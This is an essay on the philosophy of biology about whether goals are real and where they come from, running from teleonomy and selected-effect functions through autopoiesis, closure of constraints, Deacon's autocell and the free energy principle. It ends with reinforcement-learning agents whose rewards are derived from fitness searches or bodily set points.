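Biologists used the language of goals long before economists tried to derive preferences from evolution, and many were uneasy about it. Colin Pittendrigh complained in 1958 that some biologists would say a turtle came ashore and laid its eggs, but not that it came ashore to lay them. He introduced the word "teleonomic" for systems directed at an end, so that biologists could describe them without implying that the end caused the behaviour.

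Ernst Mayr restricted the word "teleonomic" to systems that run on a coded program, such as the one he believed an animal's DNA contains. His example was the wood thrush, which flies south in autumn. Saying that it migrates "in order to escape" the winter implies that a program guides its flight, while saying that it migrates "and thereby escapes" the winter leaves out why it migrates. Mayr denied that evolution itself has any goal.

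Nahas objected to genetic programs on the grounds that a program has a purpose only because someone designed it. Mayr could reply that the thrush's program has no designer and exists because thrushes that flew south left more descendants than those that stayed. But then the history of selection explains why thrushes fly south, and the words "program" and "teleonomy" add little to that explanation.

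### Functions as selected effects

Philosophers have used this history to define what a part of an organism is for. In 1973 Larry Wright proposed that X has the function Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X being there. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because hearts pump blood. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, and making the noise isn't, even though the noise is useful to doctors.

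Christopher Boorse replied with a counterexample. A scientist builds a laser, and a hose in it springs a leak. The escaping gas knocks him out before he can repair the hose. The leak is still there because it knocked him out, so by Wright's definition the leak's function is to knock him out, which seems absurd.

Ruth Millikan's 1984 account avoids this result by requiring a history of copying. A thing has a function if it descends from earlier things of its kind whose effects helped produce more copies. Hearts have such a history, but the leak was not copied from earlier leaks.

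This account can explain malfunction, which is difficult to explain with purely behavioural accounts of goals. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood, because ancestral hearts pumped blood. Most sperm never reach an egg, but fertilising one is still their function. The standard for judging that a heart is malfunctioning doesn't depend on what anyone wants, unlike the standard for the faulty thermostat.

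The standard set by selection isn't always precise. A toad snaps at flies, but also at a small dark pellet rolled past it. In the past, nearly all the small dark things that moved near toads were edible, so selection would have favoured the same behaviour whether we describe its target as food or as small dark moving things. Millikan says the target is food, because only the edible targets helped the toad's ancestors to breed. Karen Neander, who also defined functions by selection, thought that the toad's brain represents small dark moving things, because those are what its visual system responds to. Selection explains why the toad snaps at things like flies and not at things like leaves, but it may not determine which of these finer descriptions is right.

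### Selection theorems

Some writers on AI hope to derive properties that any product of selection would have, whether the selection came from breeding, market competition or the training of a machine. In *Selection Theorems*, Wentworth (2021) proposes looking for theorems about the "type signature" of agents that selection favours in a wide range of environments. In programming, a type signature specifies the kinds of input and output a piece of code has. A goal's type signature would specify whether the goal is a utility function, and whether it concerns bets, states of the world or the agent's own model of the world.

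A selection theorem might prove, without any reference to selection, that every strategy outside a certain class does worse than some strategy within it. We would then expect selection to remove the strategies outside the class. Wentworth counts the coherence theorems as an example, though he finds them unsatisfactory. He also suggests starting from observations, such as the fact that animals that stay in one place don't usually develop brains, and trying to turn them into general theorems.

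One variation on the coherence theorems produces an agent with several utility functions. Suppose a couple change their holiday plans only if both prefer the change. She prefers the mountains and he prefers the coast, so they keep whichever they booked first, even if the other is slightly discounted. No single ranking of holidays explains this, but nobody can take their money through a series of swaps that ends where it began, because they refuse any swap that makes either of them worse off.

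DragonGod, a reviewer of *Selection Theorems*, observes that the coherence theorems assume that an agent can compare any two options and that its preferences neither change nor depend on how it reached its present position. People don't meet these conditions, and neither do some financial markets that are hard to exploit. DragonGod also doubts that everything intelligent has to be an agent.

The coherence theorems connect a utility function to a system only through its behaviour, so Shah's objection applies to them. Wentworth lists as an open question whether something that behaves like an agent must also be built like one inside. A theorem that settled this could show when selection produces goals that are more than an observer's description. It would still assume a selection process, and the theorems don't explain how the first such process began.

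### Whether selection presupposes goals

Selection explains the content of an agent's goals better than the accounts considered so far. It explains why thrushes fly south, why Hawks are no more common than they are, and what would have changed either result.

Sherman and Deacon object that selection needs things that already reproduce and have functions. They add that the first living thing had no parent, and that evolution can't itself have evolved. They also think a molecule able to copy itself is too unlikely to have formed by accident. Even if one did, they say, it would have needed some way to resist decay and to pass on that ability.

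Reproduction needs something that already has a function, but selection may not. The replicator equation assumes copying, but the copying doesn't have to serve a purpose. In 1967 Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put RNA from a virus into a test tube with the chemicals needed to copy it, and repeatedly moved some of the products to a fresh tube. After 74 transfers, the RNA had lost more than four fifths of its length. Shorter molecules spread because they took less time to copy, without the RNA having any goal of being short.

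Sherman and Deacon could reply that the experiment was contaminated in the way they warn against, because the enzyme that copied the RNA came from a virus and its bacterial host, both products of a long history of selection. Spiegelman's experiment shows that selection can act on molecules without goals, but it doesn't show that such molecules could start copying themselves without help from living things.

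Millikan's definition allows a compromise in which functions arise from copying that had no function itself. The first thing that copied itself would have had no selected functions, because none of its ancestors had been selected. Its descendants could acquire them once some variants had spread because of what they did. This still leaves open how the copying began, which theories of self-maintenance try to explain.

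### Whether an inherited goal is the animal's own

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning struck a dead tree in a swamp and, by chance, turned it into an exact copy of him. If it had produced a copy of a hungry dog instead, the new dog would look for food, and would weaken if it found none. But it would have no ancestors, so on Millikan's account its stomach wouldn't be for digesting anything, and its hunger wouldn't have the function of making it eat.

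Millikan accepts such consequences. On this view, functions depend on history, just as a perfect copy of a banknote is still a forgery, and biologists don't study animals made by lightning. This is a reasonable defence of a definition of function, but it is less convincing about ownership, because the new dog needs food as much as any other dog and would starve without it, regardless of its ancestry.

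A behavior's evolutionary history can still be evidence of whose goal it serves. Certain fungi infect ants and make them leave the nest, climb a plant and bite into a leaf, where the ant dies and the fungus sheds its spores. Although the ant's own muscles do the climbing, we can attribute the climb to the fungus because such climbs have spread the fungus's descendants, not the ant's.

Robson compares nature to an employer and the individual to an employee, whose utility function nature designs to get the work done. Taken literally, this would mean that an animal's desires belong to nature, just as the thermostat's 20-degree target belonged to the resident. But nature has no wishes, so the desires cannot belong to it. This does not prove that they belong to the animal, since a marble's tendency to roll to the bottom of its bowl has no other owner either, and that does not make it the marble's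 goal.

A better reply is that selection can produce something that guides the animal now. Alger distinguishes strategies, which only describe behaviour, from preferences, which guide individuals even in situations their ancestors never met. Preferences arise within individuals through, for example, reasoning, emotions and hormones. On this view, history explains how a dog came to be hungry for meat, while its present hunger makes finding meat the dog's own goal. That is plausible for dogs, but it relies on an account of what makes a present state matter to the animal, and selection doesn't provide one.

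### Drives that no longer serve fitness

Evolved drives can also lead to behavior that reduces fitness. People eat sugar until their teeth rot, and couples use contraception. Slides for *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (2012) conclude that people sacrifice offspring for other goods. If everyone's real goal were to leave as many descendants as possible, a couple happily childless by choice would be failing at their own goal without noticing.

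This is a good objection to the claim that organisms want fitness, but the evolutionary account doesn't need that claim. If selection builds desires for food and sex because these used to lead to offspring, the desires will continue when food and sex no longer do so. Robson's theory therefore predicts a gap between what organisms want and what increases their fitness, as with the couple, who want each other's company and have it.

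It is harder to say what an animal's goal is when it has no wishes to consult. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which for most of their history was the sea. On a beach with hotels behind it, many crawl inland towards the lights. An experimenter who moved a lamp and watched the hatchlings follow it would conclude that they were seeking light. On Millikan's account, the purpose of crawling towards the light is to reach the sea.

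Both descriptions can be right, because a hatchling turns towards light, and hatchlings evolved to do this because light led their ancestors to the sea. But a hatchling that reaches the hotel has succeeded by the first description and failed by the second. We can call this a failure because of its ancestors' history, but also because the hatchling will dry out and die in the car park, which would be just as bad for it if it had no ancestors.

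## Self-maintenance as a source of goals

The hatchling in the car park will dry out and die whatever its ancestors did. Several biologists and philosophers have tried to base an account of goals on facts like this. They claim that a system that must act to keep existing thereby has something at stake. Water is good for the hatchling and hot tarmac is bad for it because of how they affect the activity that keeps it alive. This standard doesn't depend on the hatchling's ancestry or on anyone assigning it. A stone may last ten thousand years, but it does nothing to make itself last, so sun and rain are neither good nor bad for it.

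The claim gives Jonas's idea of need a form that biologists could test. If the claim is right, it answers the ownership question, because the standard comes from the system's own activity. It could also help answer the origin question if such systems can form from parts that maintain nothing.

### From autopoiesis to adaptivity

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela looked for an organisation that all living things share. Biologists often define life by a list of properties such as growth and reproduction, but mules are alive and sterile. Maturana and Varela called the shared organisation autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-making. *A heterogenetic theory of living systems* (2026) describes a living organisation as both the producer and the product of its own activity, and as making its own boundary. A bacterium, for example, builds the membrane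 that separates it from the pond. A car factory is not autopoietic, because it makes cars and somebody else has to build the factory.

In 1974 Varela, Maturana and their colleague Ricardo Uribe illustrated the idea with a simple computer model. A catalyst moves among particles of raw material and joins them into links. The links bond into a chain, which may close into a ring around the catalyst. Raw material can pass through the ring, but links can't. Now and then a link in the ring decays and leaves a gap, which loose links inside the ring can fill. The ring can outlast its links because the catalyst keeps making new ones and the ring keeps them nearby.

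Maturana and Varela didn't think this gave the ring, or a bacterium, a purpose. They thought purposes belonged to an observer's description and that biologists could do without them.

Varela later changed his mind, partly through reading Jonas. The original theory described how an organism holds together but not why anything matters to it, and he and Andreas Weber tried to fill this gap in a 2002 paper. They argued that an organism that must keep producing itself or die has a point of view from which some things are welcome and others are threats. Sugar, for example, is food only because there are organisms, such as bacteria, that can live on it.

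Sachs reports that Mario Villalobos and Dave Ward object to this step. They argue that Jonas starts from what people know about their own lives and extends it to all living things, which is the kind of anthropomorphism that biology tries to avoid. They also say that Varela and his followers assume self-production is purposive without showing how purpose arises from it.

Ezequiel Di Paolo found a different gap, which is that autopoiesis is all or nothing. A system either keeps producing itself or falls apart. By the original theory, a bacterium in water with just enough sugar is no worse off than it would be in richer water, since it maintains itself in both, and a slow fall in the sugar does it no harm until it dies. In 2005 Di Paolo proposed that a system with concerns of its own also needs adaptivity. An adaptive system can tell changes that bring it closer to the limits of its survival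 from changes that take it further away, and it acts to turn the first kind into the second. An adaptive bacterium swims towards richer water while it still has enough to live on, whereas Ashby's homeostat changed its connections only after a magnet had swung too far.

Adaptivity is a form of feedback control, so it again requires a set point. But an adaptive organism avoids crossing limits beyond which the controller itself would break down, whereas a heating system can let the room freeze without damaging its own parts.

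### Closure of constraints

The term "self-production" is still loose, since a flame also seems to keep itself going. Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, make it more precise by distinguishing processes from constraints. A process is a change that uses energy or matter, such as a chemical reaction or a flow of blood. A constraint acts on a process but stays the same, in the relevant respect, while the process happens. Artery walls, for example, direct each pulse of blood and are no different afterwards, though they wear over the years and the body has to repair them.

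Constraints make it possible to get work out of energy. Logan's (2012) *Review and Précis of Terrence Deacon's Incomplete Nature* gives the example of an engine cylinder. Petrol that explodes in the open pushes in every direction, but the cylinder directs the explosion against the piston.

A system has closure of constraints if each constraint depends on at least one of the others for its upkeep and helps to maintain at least one of them. A cell with only three constraints would look like this:

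| Constraint | Process it channels | What the process helps renew |
|---|---|---|
| Ribosomes | Amino acids join into a protein | An enzyme |
| Enzyme | Small molecules react to form fats | The membrane |
| Membrane | Molecules drift in and out of the cell | The ribosomes, whose building materials it keeps in |

A ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, can make one in under a minute without being changed itself. It is a constraint on that timescale, though the cell produces it over a longer period. A real cell has thousands of constraints, but if any of these three disappeared for good, the other two would disappear too.

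The cell is closed only in this respect. It still has to get rid of waste and take in food, which supplies the energy that the constraints direct. Sachs thinks this combination explains the "needful freedom" that Jonas saw in living things. The constraints protect the organism from many changes around it, which makes it partly independent, but it can maintain them only by drawing on its surroundings.

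*Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* (2024) contrasts cells with cars, which do not construct their own constraints. A car engine pumps the oil that slows its own wear, but it does not make its own cylinders.

A candle flame is a harder case because it helps sustain itself. Its heat melts the wax, which climbs the wick and burns, producing more heat. *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* (2024) classes candles, tornadoes and the water cycle as systems whose processes keep one another going but whose constraints don't necessarily do so. The flame, for example, didn't make the wick and can't replace it. A whirlpool in a bath similarly depends on a plughole and tub sides that it didn't make. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) places the start of active self-maintenance between a flame and a cell.

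The line isn't perfectly sharp. A river cuts the bed that steers it, so the water partly makes its own constraint. We can exclude the river because a dry bed may keep its shape for centuries without the current to maintain it. But organisms don't make all their constraints either, and Sachs admits that it isn't entirely clear why adding more constraints should turn a self-organising system into a self-determining one. Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, accept that the status of flames and similar systems is controversial. They also concede that a symbiosis or an ecosystem might have closure. If so, an ecosystem such as a pond could have a purpose of its own, beyond those of the organisms living in it.

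Closure helps to decide whether a pilot and an aeroplane form one purposeful system. The pilot's heart and lungs maintain each other, while mechanics maintain the aeroplane. During a flight, though, the cabin keeps the pilot breathing and the pilot keeps the aeroplane from crashing. Whether the two form one system seems to depend on whether we consider an hour of flight or a whole year.

*A Matter of Time* (2026) accepts this kind of dependence. Closure is a relation between parts, so no one can see it under a microscope, and any claim that a system has it is a hypothesis about a chosen target. Researchers can test the hypothesis by separating candidate constraints from the faster processes, drawing a graph of what produces or repairs what, and then disturbing each candidate. They also check that the damage isn't due to some general effect, such as a loss of energy. The paper recommends reporting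 how strong the evidence is on several counts rather than a yes or no.

### Deacon's autocell

Closure describes a system that already maintains itself. Sherman and Deacon wanted to know how such a system could form from chemicals that had no purpose. They proposed the autocell, the hypothetical molecular system mentioned earlier, which Deacon later renamed the autogen.

Suppose molecule A speeds up the production of molecule B, B speeds up the production of C, and C speeds up the production of A. Chemists call such a group an autocatalytic set. With plenty of raw material, the amounts of all three double with each round. But the raw material soon runs out, the molecules drift apart, and the process ends. The set was only some molecules that happened to be near one another, so no individual thing kept itself going.

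Now suppose the reactions also make a by-product whose molecules fit together into a hollow shell, as the proteins around many viruses do. Shells will tend to form near A, B and C, where the by-product is most common, so some will close around a few molecules of each. Inside a closed shell, the reactions stop when the raw material runs out, but the catalysts can't drift apart. Sooner or later a collision breaks the shell. If there is raw material nearby, the reactions start again and make more catalysts and shell molecules, and new shells close around the catalysts.

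Sherman and Deacon point out that a broken autocell may leave several complete ones behind, which is a simple form of reproduction. But many shells will close without a full set of catalysts. If A, B and C are equally common and a shell encloses three molecules at random, the chance of getting one of each is only 22 per cent. With six molecules, the chance of getting at least one of each rises to 74 per cent. Even if every shell later broke open in a good place, each complete one would then have to produce about 1.35 new shells on average to keep the number of complete shells steady. With five kinds of catalyst, six molecules would include all five only 12 per cent of the time.

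Logan explains why autocatalysis and shell-building last when combined, though neither would last alone. Autocatalysis uses up its materials and its catalysts disperse, while shell-building uses up the shell molecules. When the two are combined, autocatalysis supplies the shell molecules and the shell keeps the catalysts from dispersing.

Sherman and Deacon claim that the autocell has several features of purpose. The shell's function is to protect the catalysts, because protecting them helps preserve the reactions that make shells. The autocell is a minimal self, because it keeps its organisation while its molecules change and even while no energy flows through it. Raw material is good for it, and a molecule that blocked one of its catalysts would be bad. Its activity has an end, rebuilding the same arrangement. It represents its surroundings as a shoeprint represents a shoe, because its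 catalysts fit a particular raw material. This representation is wrong if that material is absent. Autocells could also evolve, because one that picked up a better catalyst would leave more copies.

They acknowledge that it has no genes and no continuous metabolism, and that it gets its energy from the bonds in its raw material. It opens when something happens to hit it, whether or not there is anything nearby to use. In Di Paolo's terms, it isn't adaptive.

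No one had built an autocell when the idea was published in 2007, and the accompanying animation illustrates the mechanism but doesn't test it. In 2012 Logan still described the autocell as an "empirically testable" model. Each step is familiar chemistry, but the argument depends on finding one set of molecules that carries out all the steps at compatible speeds.

As a thought experiment, the autocell comes closer than selection to meeting the two demands on an explanation of goals. Nothing in the starting mixture has a function, so Sherman and Deacon avoid the watchmaker's mistake they describe, at least in theory. The model also shows what would have produced a different result, since different catalysts would have made a different raw material "good".

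It is less clear that the result is a goal. If you snap a crystal of alum in two and leave the pieces in a strong alum solution, both will grow. The crystal has restored itself and multiplied, but few people would say that the solution was good for it. Sherman and Deacon would reply that a crystal involves only one process, whereas the autocell depends on two that preserve each other. That difference is real, but Bedau's pendulum with two restoring forces had no goal either. We still need a reason to think that two processes that sustain each other have a good of their own.

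### Fodor's charge of circularity

Deacon gave a much longer version of his theory in *Incomplete Nature* (2012), where he uses "teleodynamic" for organisation that exists because of the consequences of its own continuation. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, in a hostile review for the London Review of Books, admitted to skipping parts of the book. He suspected that its technical vocabulary often hid Deacon's assumption of what he set out to explain.

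Fodor's argument begins with aboutness, the property by which a thought can be about George Washington although he is dead. Consciousness is always of something, and a mechanism with a function is supposed to do something, so both already involve a relation of this kind. A theory of purpose therefore can't take aboutness for granted. Fodor thinks Deacon does so in writing that people experience resistance to change in the brain as the intensity of an emotion, because the theory needed to explain how anything can be experienced as anything.

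Fodor also doubts that calling purpose emergent helps explain it. An army can overrun a country and a single soldier can't, but the army is just the soldiers taken together.

The second complaint is weaker against the autocell than against the book. Sherman and Deacon deny that an autocell is greater than the sum of its parts. They say only that the parts do something in this arrangement that they don't do in others, which Fodor could accept. The charge of circularity doesn't apply to the chemistry either, since we can describe how a shell forms, closes and breaks without mentioning aims or meanings. It does apply when Sherman and Deacon go on to describe what the shell does as being for the good of the whole. They define a function as whatever helps to continue the dynamics that sustain it. They are free to define the word this way, but the definition doesn't show that a thing with such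 functions is better off when they succeed.

### Preferences as expectations

The British neuroscientist Karl Friston has tried to connect self-maintenance with the mathematics of information. His free energy principle starts from the fact that an organism can survive in only a small range of states. A living fish, for example, is nearly always in water. Friston treats the organism as if it had a statistical model of what it will sense, in which the states that suit it are highly probable. To survive, it has to avoid sensations that are too improbable under this model.

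It can't calculate that improbability directly, so it reduces a quantity called free energy, which is never smaller:

F = −log₂ p(o) + D

Here o is what the organism senses, and p(o) is the probability of sensing o under the organism's model. The first term is called surprise, but it doesn't require a feeling, so even a plant could have it. D measures how far the organism's present estimate of the causes of its sensations is from the best estimate the model allows. It is zero if the two estimates are the same and positive otherwise. An organism can reduce F by improving its estimate, which is perception, or by acting so that it senses something more probable under its model.

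Suppose a lizard's model assigns a probability of 8/9 to feeling warm and 1/9 to feeling cold. If it feels cold, its surprise is log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. If it moves into the sun and warms up, its surprise drops to about 0.17 bits. In this account, which doesn't mention wanting to be warm, the lizard acts as if it expected warmth and makes that expectation come true.

But the lizard could also reduce its surprise by learning to expect the cold. After enough mornings in the shade, its model would give cold a probability of 8/9, and the lizard could stay there until it died. The theory has to prevent this by holding some expectations fixed. A fixed expectation of warmth that the lizard acts to fulfil functions as a set point.

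It also serves as a payoff. If we give warmth a utility of 3 and cold a utility of 0, and make the probability of each outcome proportional to 2 raised to its utility, we get 8/9 and 1/9 again. The outcomes differ in surprise by exactly 3 bits. The same rule turns any utilities over a finite list of outcomes into expectations, so writing preferences as expectations doesn't explain the preferences.

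Critics of the principle have asked why animals don't shut themselves in a dark room, where little could surprise them. Friston and his colleagues reply that an animal with a forager's body expects to move about and eat, so a long stay in a dark room would greatly surprise it. That is a fair answer, but it relies on an expectation that comes from outside the principle.

A creature's goals might come from its own existence. A thing that persists must spend most of its time in certain states, and we can call those the states it expects. But this is also true of a stone, which has no goals. An animal's usual states also aren't always the ones it prefers. A dog kept chained in a yard may be cold on most nights of its life and will still run indoors if the chain breaks. The relevant expectations might instead belong to dogs in general and reflect the conditions in which their ancestors survived.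 That is plausible, but then natural selection explains the content of the goal, and the free energy principle describes how the dog pursues it.

### Norms and conditions

All these accounts derive what is good for a system, or what its parts ought to do, from what the system needs in order to exist. In the theory of closure, for example, a heart that stops has malfunctioned because the body can't go on existing unless the heart pumps.

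Nahas reports that the philosopher Luca Corti objects to this move. Corti accepts that closure identifies the real conditions on which an organism's existence depends, but these conditions aren't enough to establish a norm. A flame can't exist without oxygen, and nobody infers from this that there ought to be oxygen. To get from "the body will die unless the heart pumps" to "the heart ought to pump", we have to add that the body's existence has value, and the theory of constraints doesn't imply that. The theory's defenders often say that an organism must eat to survive, but this only means that it will die if it doesn't eat.

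The gap is smaller because the theory needs only a standard by which an organism itself can do well or badly. Drought is bad for a dandelion by that standard, whether or not anyone ought to water it, and even if a gardener is glad to see it die.

The self-maintenance account has to explain why survival is that standard for a dandelion but not for a flame. Closure gives one reason, since a dandelion grows the roots that get it water, whereas a flame can't make a wick. Adaptivity gives another. In dry weather a dandelion closes the pores in its leaves to lose less water, so it responds differently to drought than to rain before the drought has killed it.

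The things that have both closure and adaptivity are roughly the things that most people think can be well or badly off. This is some evidence that need consists in closure and adaptivity, but it isn't proof, because someone who thinks plants have no good of their own could accept all the biology without changing their mind.

### Goals that do not serve survival

An organism may have goals other than survival, even if survival is good for it. Nahas argues that the closure theory leaves no room for such goals, because it uses a system's contribution to its own existence to explain both why the system has a purpose and what that purpose is. Every organism would then have one goal, to go on existing. But people whistle, which doesn't affect their survival, and smoke, which shortens their lives. Some animals injure themselves under extreme stress.

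Defenders of the theory can say that actions, like organs, serve survival in many indirect ways. A kitten that chases a ball of wool, for example, is practising for catching mice. This may explain play, but it is hard to see how it could explain smoking. It also doesn't account for salmon that die after spawning. We could count the whole lineage of salmon as the system that maintains itself, since spawning helps the lineage survive. But spawning would then be the lineage's goal rather than the individual salmon's, much as Kenton and colleagues' test made the cuckoo chick only part of an agent.

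In 2017 Di Paolo, Thomas Buhrmann and Xabier Barandiaran suggested that habits can maintain themselves, rather as organisms do. The more often a smoker lights a cigarette after dinner, the more strongly dinner prompts him to light another. Because the habit sustains itself, it could have a norm of its own that has nothing to do with staying alive.

Nahas finds two odd consequences in the view that an action's goal is whatever keeps the habit going. A diner who waves at a waiter would be waving so that she can wave again, when obviously she wants the waiter to come. The goal would also belong to the habit and not to her. The clearest example of a self-maintaining pattern of action might be alien hand syndrome, in which a person's hand moves against their will. Addiction is a more common example, and most people would call it a loss of control over one's own goals.

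A related difficulty is specifying what has to survive. *A heterogenetic theory of living systems* describes closure as a fixed point, meaning that an organisation's activity produces that same organisation again. It contrasts this with the historical side of life, in which the possibilities themselves change. A tadpole loses its gills and absorbs its tail as it becomes a frog. This destroys some of the constraints that had kept it alive, yet the change is a success for the animal. To judge it a success, we need to know what kind of animal it is, as well as whether something has continued to exist.

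### The ecological account

The philosophers Denis Walsh and Fermín Fulda think we can observe agency, so they don't try to derive it from chemistry. Their ecological account defines an agent by three ideas that depend on one another. An agent's repertoire is the range of things it can do. An affordance, a term they take from the psychologist James Gibson, is what a situation allows the agent to do, as a tree allows a squirrel to escape from a dog. A goal is a state that the agent reliably reaches in many circumstances by choosing from its repertoire according to the affordances of each.

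In this account, a goal explains an action by showing why the action was needed. If the squirrel had had a different goal, it would have done something else. The psychologist William James contrasted Romeo with iron filings. Filings drawn to a magnet will press for ever against a card placed in the way, but Romeo will find a way round a wall between him and Juliet.

Nahas considers whether these are only explanations by equilibrium. The sex ratio, for instance, tends to return to about one to one wherever it starts, because parents who produce the rarer sex have more grandchildren. He replies by comparing a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl with a mouse walking to some cheese there. A frightened mouse will give up the cheese and jump out, but the ball can only roll to the bottom.

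A marble in an egg box also changes direction and settles in another hollow if somebody shakes the box, so changing direction isn't enough to distinguish the mouse. The mouse differs because jumping out is an appropriate response to danger, and calling the jump "appropriate" already implies that something matters to the mouse.

Nahas argues that goals belong to a way of life. A squirrel buries acorns, licks its wounds, fights its rivals and climbs trees to escape dogs. These activities fit together as a squirrel's way of life. He calls the aim of each activity a goal and the way of life itself an end. Jonas said that an organism's being is its own doing, which Nahas takes to mean that an organism keeps itself in existence as a particular kind of creature.

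This deals better with salmon and tadpoles, because spawning and metamorphosis are parts of their ways of life. It also fits a case Nahas takes from the biologist Mary Jane West-Eberhard. A goat born without working forelegs learned to move about on its hind legs, and as it grew, its spine, pelvis and muscles developed differently from those of other goats. Natural selection had not adapted its ancestors to walking upright. The changes fitted together because they helped this goat move about and feed, so it was still living a goat's life, though in an unusual way.

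Nahas admits that the ecological account assumes what the theory of closure tries to explain, and quotes Bertrand Russell on the advantages of "theft over honest toil". He defends the account by saying that biologists can't explain behaviour without goals, and that being indispensable in this way can justify using a concept in science. Fulda compares agency with viscosity, which engineers measure and use to explain how syrup pours without mentioning molecules.

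Viscosity was a useful concept before anyone could explain it. In 1860 James Clerk Maxwell derived the viscosity of a gas from the motion of its molecules and found, to his surprise, that it shouldn't depend on density, a prediction nobody would have reached by watching gases flow. Agency may likewise be a useful concept while its explanation is still missing. Observation also needs a check, because Marken's drifting number felt alive to people who watched it resist them.

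A squirrel's way of life can explain why it buries acorns, since it has to eat in winter, and why its teeth suit its diet. But it also leaves open why squirrels exist, and how anything came to have a way of life when there had once been only chemicals. Nahas accepts that the theory of closure addresses a different question, how such an organisation can exist at all, and that the two accounts are compatible.

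## Artificial agents built to generate their own goals

Engineers build their agents, so they can check which goals they put in and whether others appeared later, whereas biologists study organisms that already have goals.

Many of these agents use reinforcement learning. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) quote the standard definition of it as learning how to match actions to situations to maximise a numerical reward. The designer supplies a reward function, which gives the agent a number at each step, and the agent learns by trial and error a policy that earns as much reward as possible. Later rewards usually count for less. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for a little over a third of an immediate one.

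Suppose the robot on the five-place track earns a point for every step it spends at the third place. After enough tries, it will go straight there from either end and stay. It will also learn that the second place is worth reaching, because the third is next to it. The robot has acquired a subgoal that nobody wrote down, but if the designer moves the points to the fifth place, the subgoal will change too.

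The theory therefore takes the reward function as given, just like a set point or a payoff. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) observe that the theory is completely insensitive to the source of rewards. They consider this a strength, because the same methods work for any reward, and a weakness, because it leaves the nature of rewards unexplained.

### A search for the best reward

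Singh, Lewis and Barto treated the reward function as something to discover. They began with a fitness function, which scores an agent's whole life, and called a reward function optimal if agents that learn from it have the highest average fitness across a range of environments. The agent receives the reward but not the fitness score.

In their main experiment, an agent lived on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Eating relieved its hunger for one step and added 1 to its fitness. Drinking added nothing, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat, and after a drink the thirst came back with a probability of one in ten at each step. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to every combination of hunger and thirst, and let agents learn for 75,000 steps. This was the best one:

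| State of the agent | Fitness gained | Best reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The agent was hungry most of the time, so the first two rows matter most. Together they penalise thirst by 0.04, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. Every reward function that did better than the best one based on hunger alone also penalised thirst. The size of the penalty mattered, because some rewards made relief from thirst so attractive that the agent didn't eat often enough.

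A second experiment produced something like curiosity. Food was inside two boxes, and an agent could eat it only in the step after opening a box. In one version the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps, so the agent could not raise its fitness during that time. The best of 54,000 reward functions penalized hunger less when a box was half-open. Agents with this reward learned to open the empty boxes and began eating as soon as food appeared.

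These results explain the content of a drive. The agent avoids thirst because it can't eat while thirsty, and a penalty for thirst would presumably have been useless otherwise. The results also support Robson's claim that animals need drives for things other than offspring because they don't live long enough to learn from offspring alone. With unlimited time, an agent rewarded only for relieving hunger should also learn to drink.

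But the researchers chose the fitness function and decided that rewards could depend on thirst. In nature, nobody has to choose what counts as fitness, because some animals leave more descendants than others. The experiment models how selection could shape drives, but its agents still depend on a standard that the researchers gave them.

### Rewards from bodily needs

Another approach derives rewards from the state of a body. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe an animal by several quantities, such as its temperature and blood sugar, each with a set point. Its drive is its distance from all the set points together:

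D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the present value of quantity i, hᵢ* is its set point, and m and n determine how quickly the drive grows. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

Let n = 4 and m = 2. An animal that is 3 units short of food has a drive of 9. A meal worth 1 unit reduces the drive to 4, so its reward is 5. The same meal has a reward of 1 if the animal is only 1 unit short, and −1 if the animal is already full. For an animal 3 units short of both food and water, the meal's reward is only about 2.9, so thirst makes food less rewarding.

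Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximises its discounted rewards also keeps its body as close as possible to the set points over time. In discrete steps, the reason is short. Each reward is a difference between two successive drives, so most of the terms combine:

Σ γᵗrₜ = D₀ − (1 − γ) Σ γᵗDₜ₊₁, with both sums starting at t = 0

The animal can't change its initial drive, D₀, so it earns the most reward by keeping its later drives small. Without discounting, the total reward would depend only on the animal's starting and final states, so starving all day and then eating a large supper would be as good as eating regular meals.

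The theory also explains actions that an animal takes before it needs anything. In one experiment, animals received a signal each day, followed by an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the signal but no alcohol, and the animals became warmer than normal. A simulated agent with the reward above learned the same response, because warming up in advance kept it closer to its set point.

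This explains why food is rewarding before dinner and unpleasant after it, which a fixed payoff for food doesn't. But the set points are still inputs. An engineer could give a robot a set point of 3 units of gravel in its stomach, and it would learn to find gravel as efficiently as it would learn to find food.

### Machines that can be damaged

The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio wanted to avoid such arbitrary set points. In their 2019 paper, *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, they complain that people who define intelligence as achieving goals leave open "whose goals?" They propose robots made of soft materials that regulate the state of their own bodies, with self-preservation as an overall goal. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* summarises the proposal as building a robot that can sense danger to its own existence,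 and would then have to develop feelings to guide it. But a machine can sense danger without feeling anything or even trying to escape, as a smoke alarm does when it detects a fire that is about to melt it.

Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, tested part of the idea in software. They trained a neural network to recognise handwritten digits. At regular intervals, such as every hundredth image, the network could take or reject a digit. Taking a 5 or higher raised its learning rate (how much the network changes after each example), and taking a 4 or lower reduced the rate. Before each choice, the program simulated the network on its most recent images at both the new and old rates. The network took the digit if the new rate gave better accuracy.

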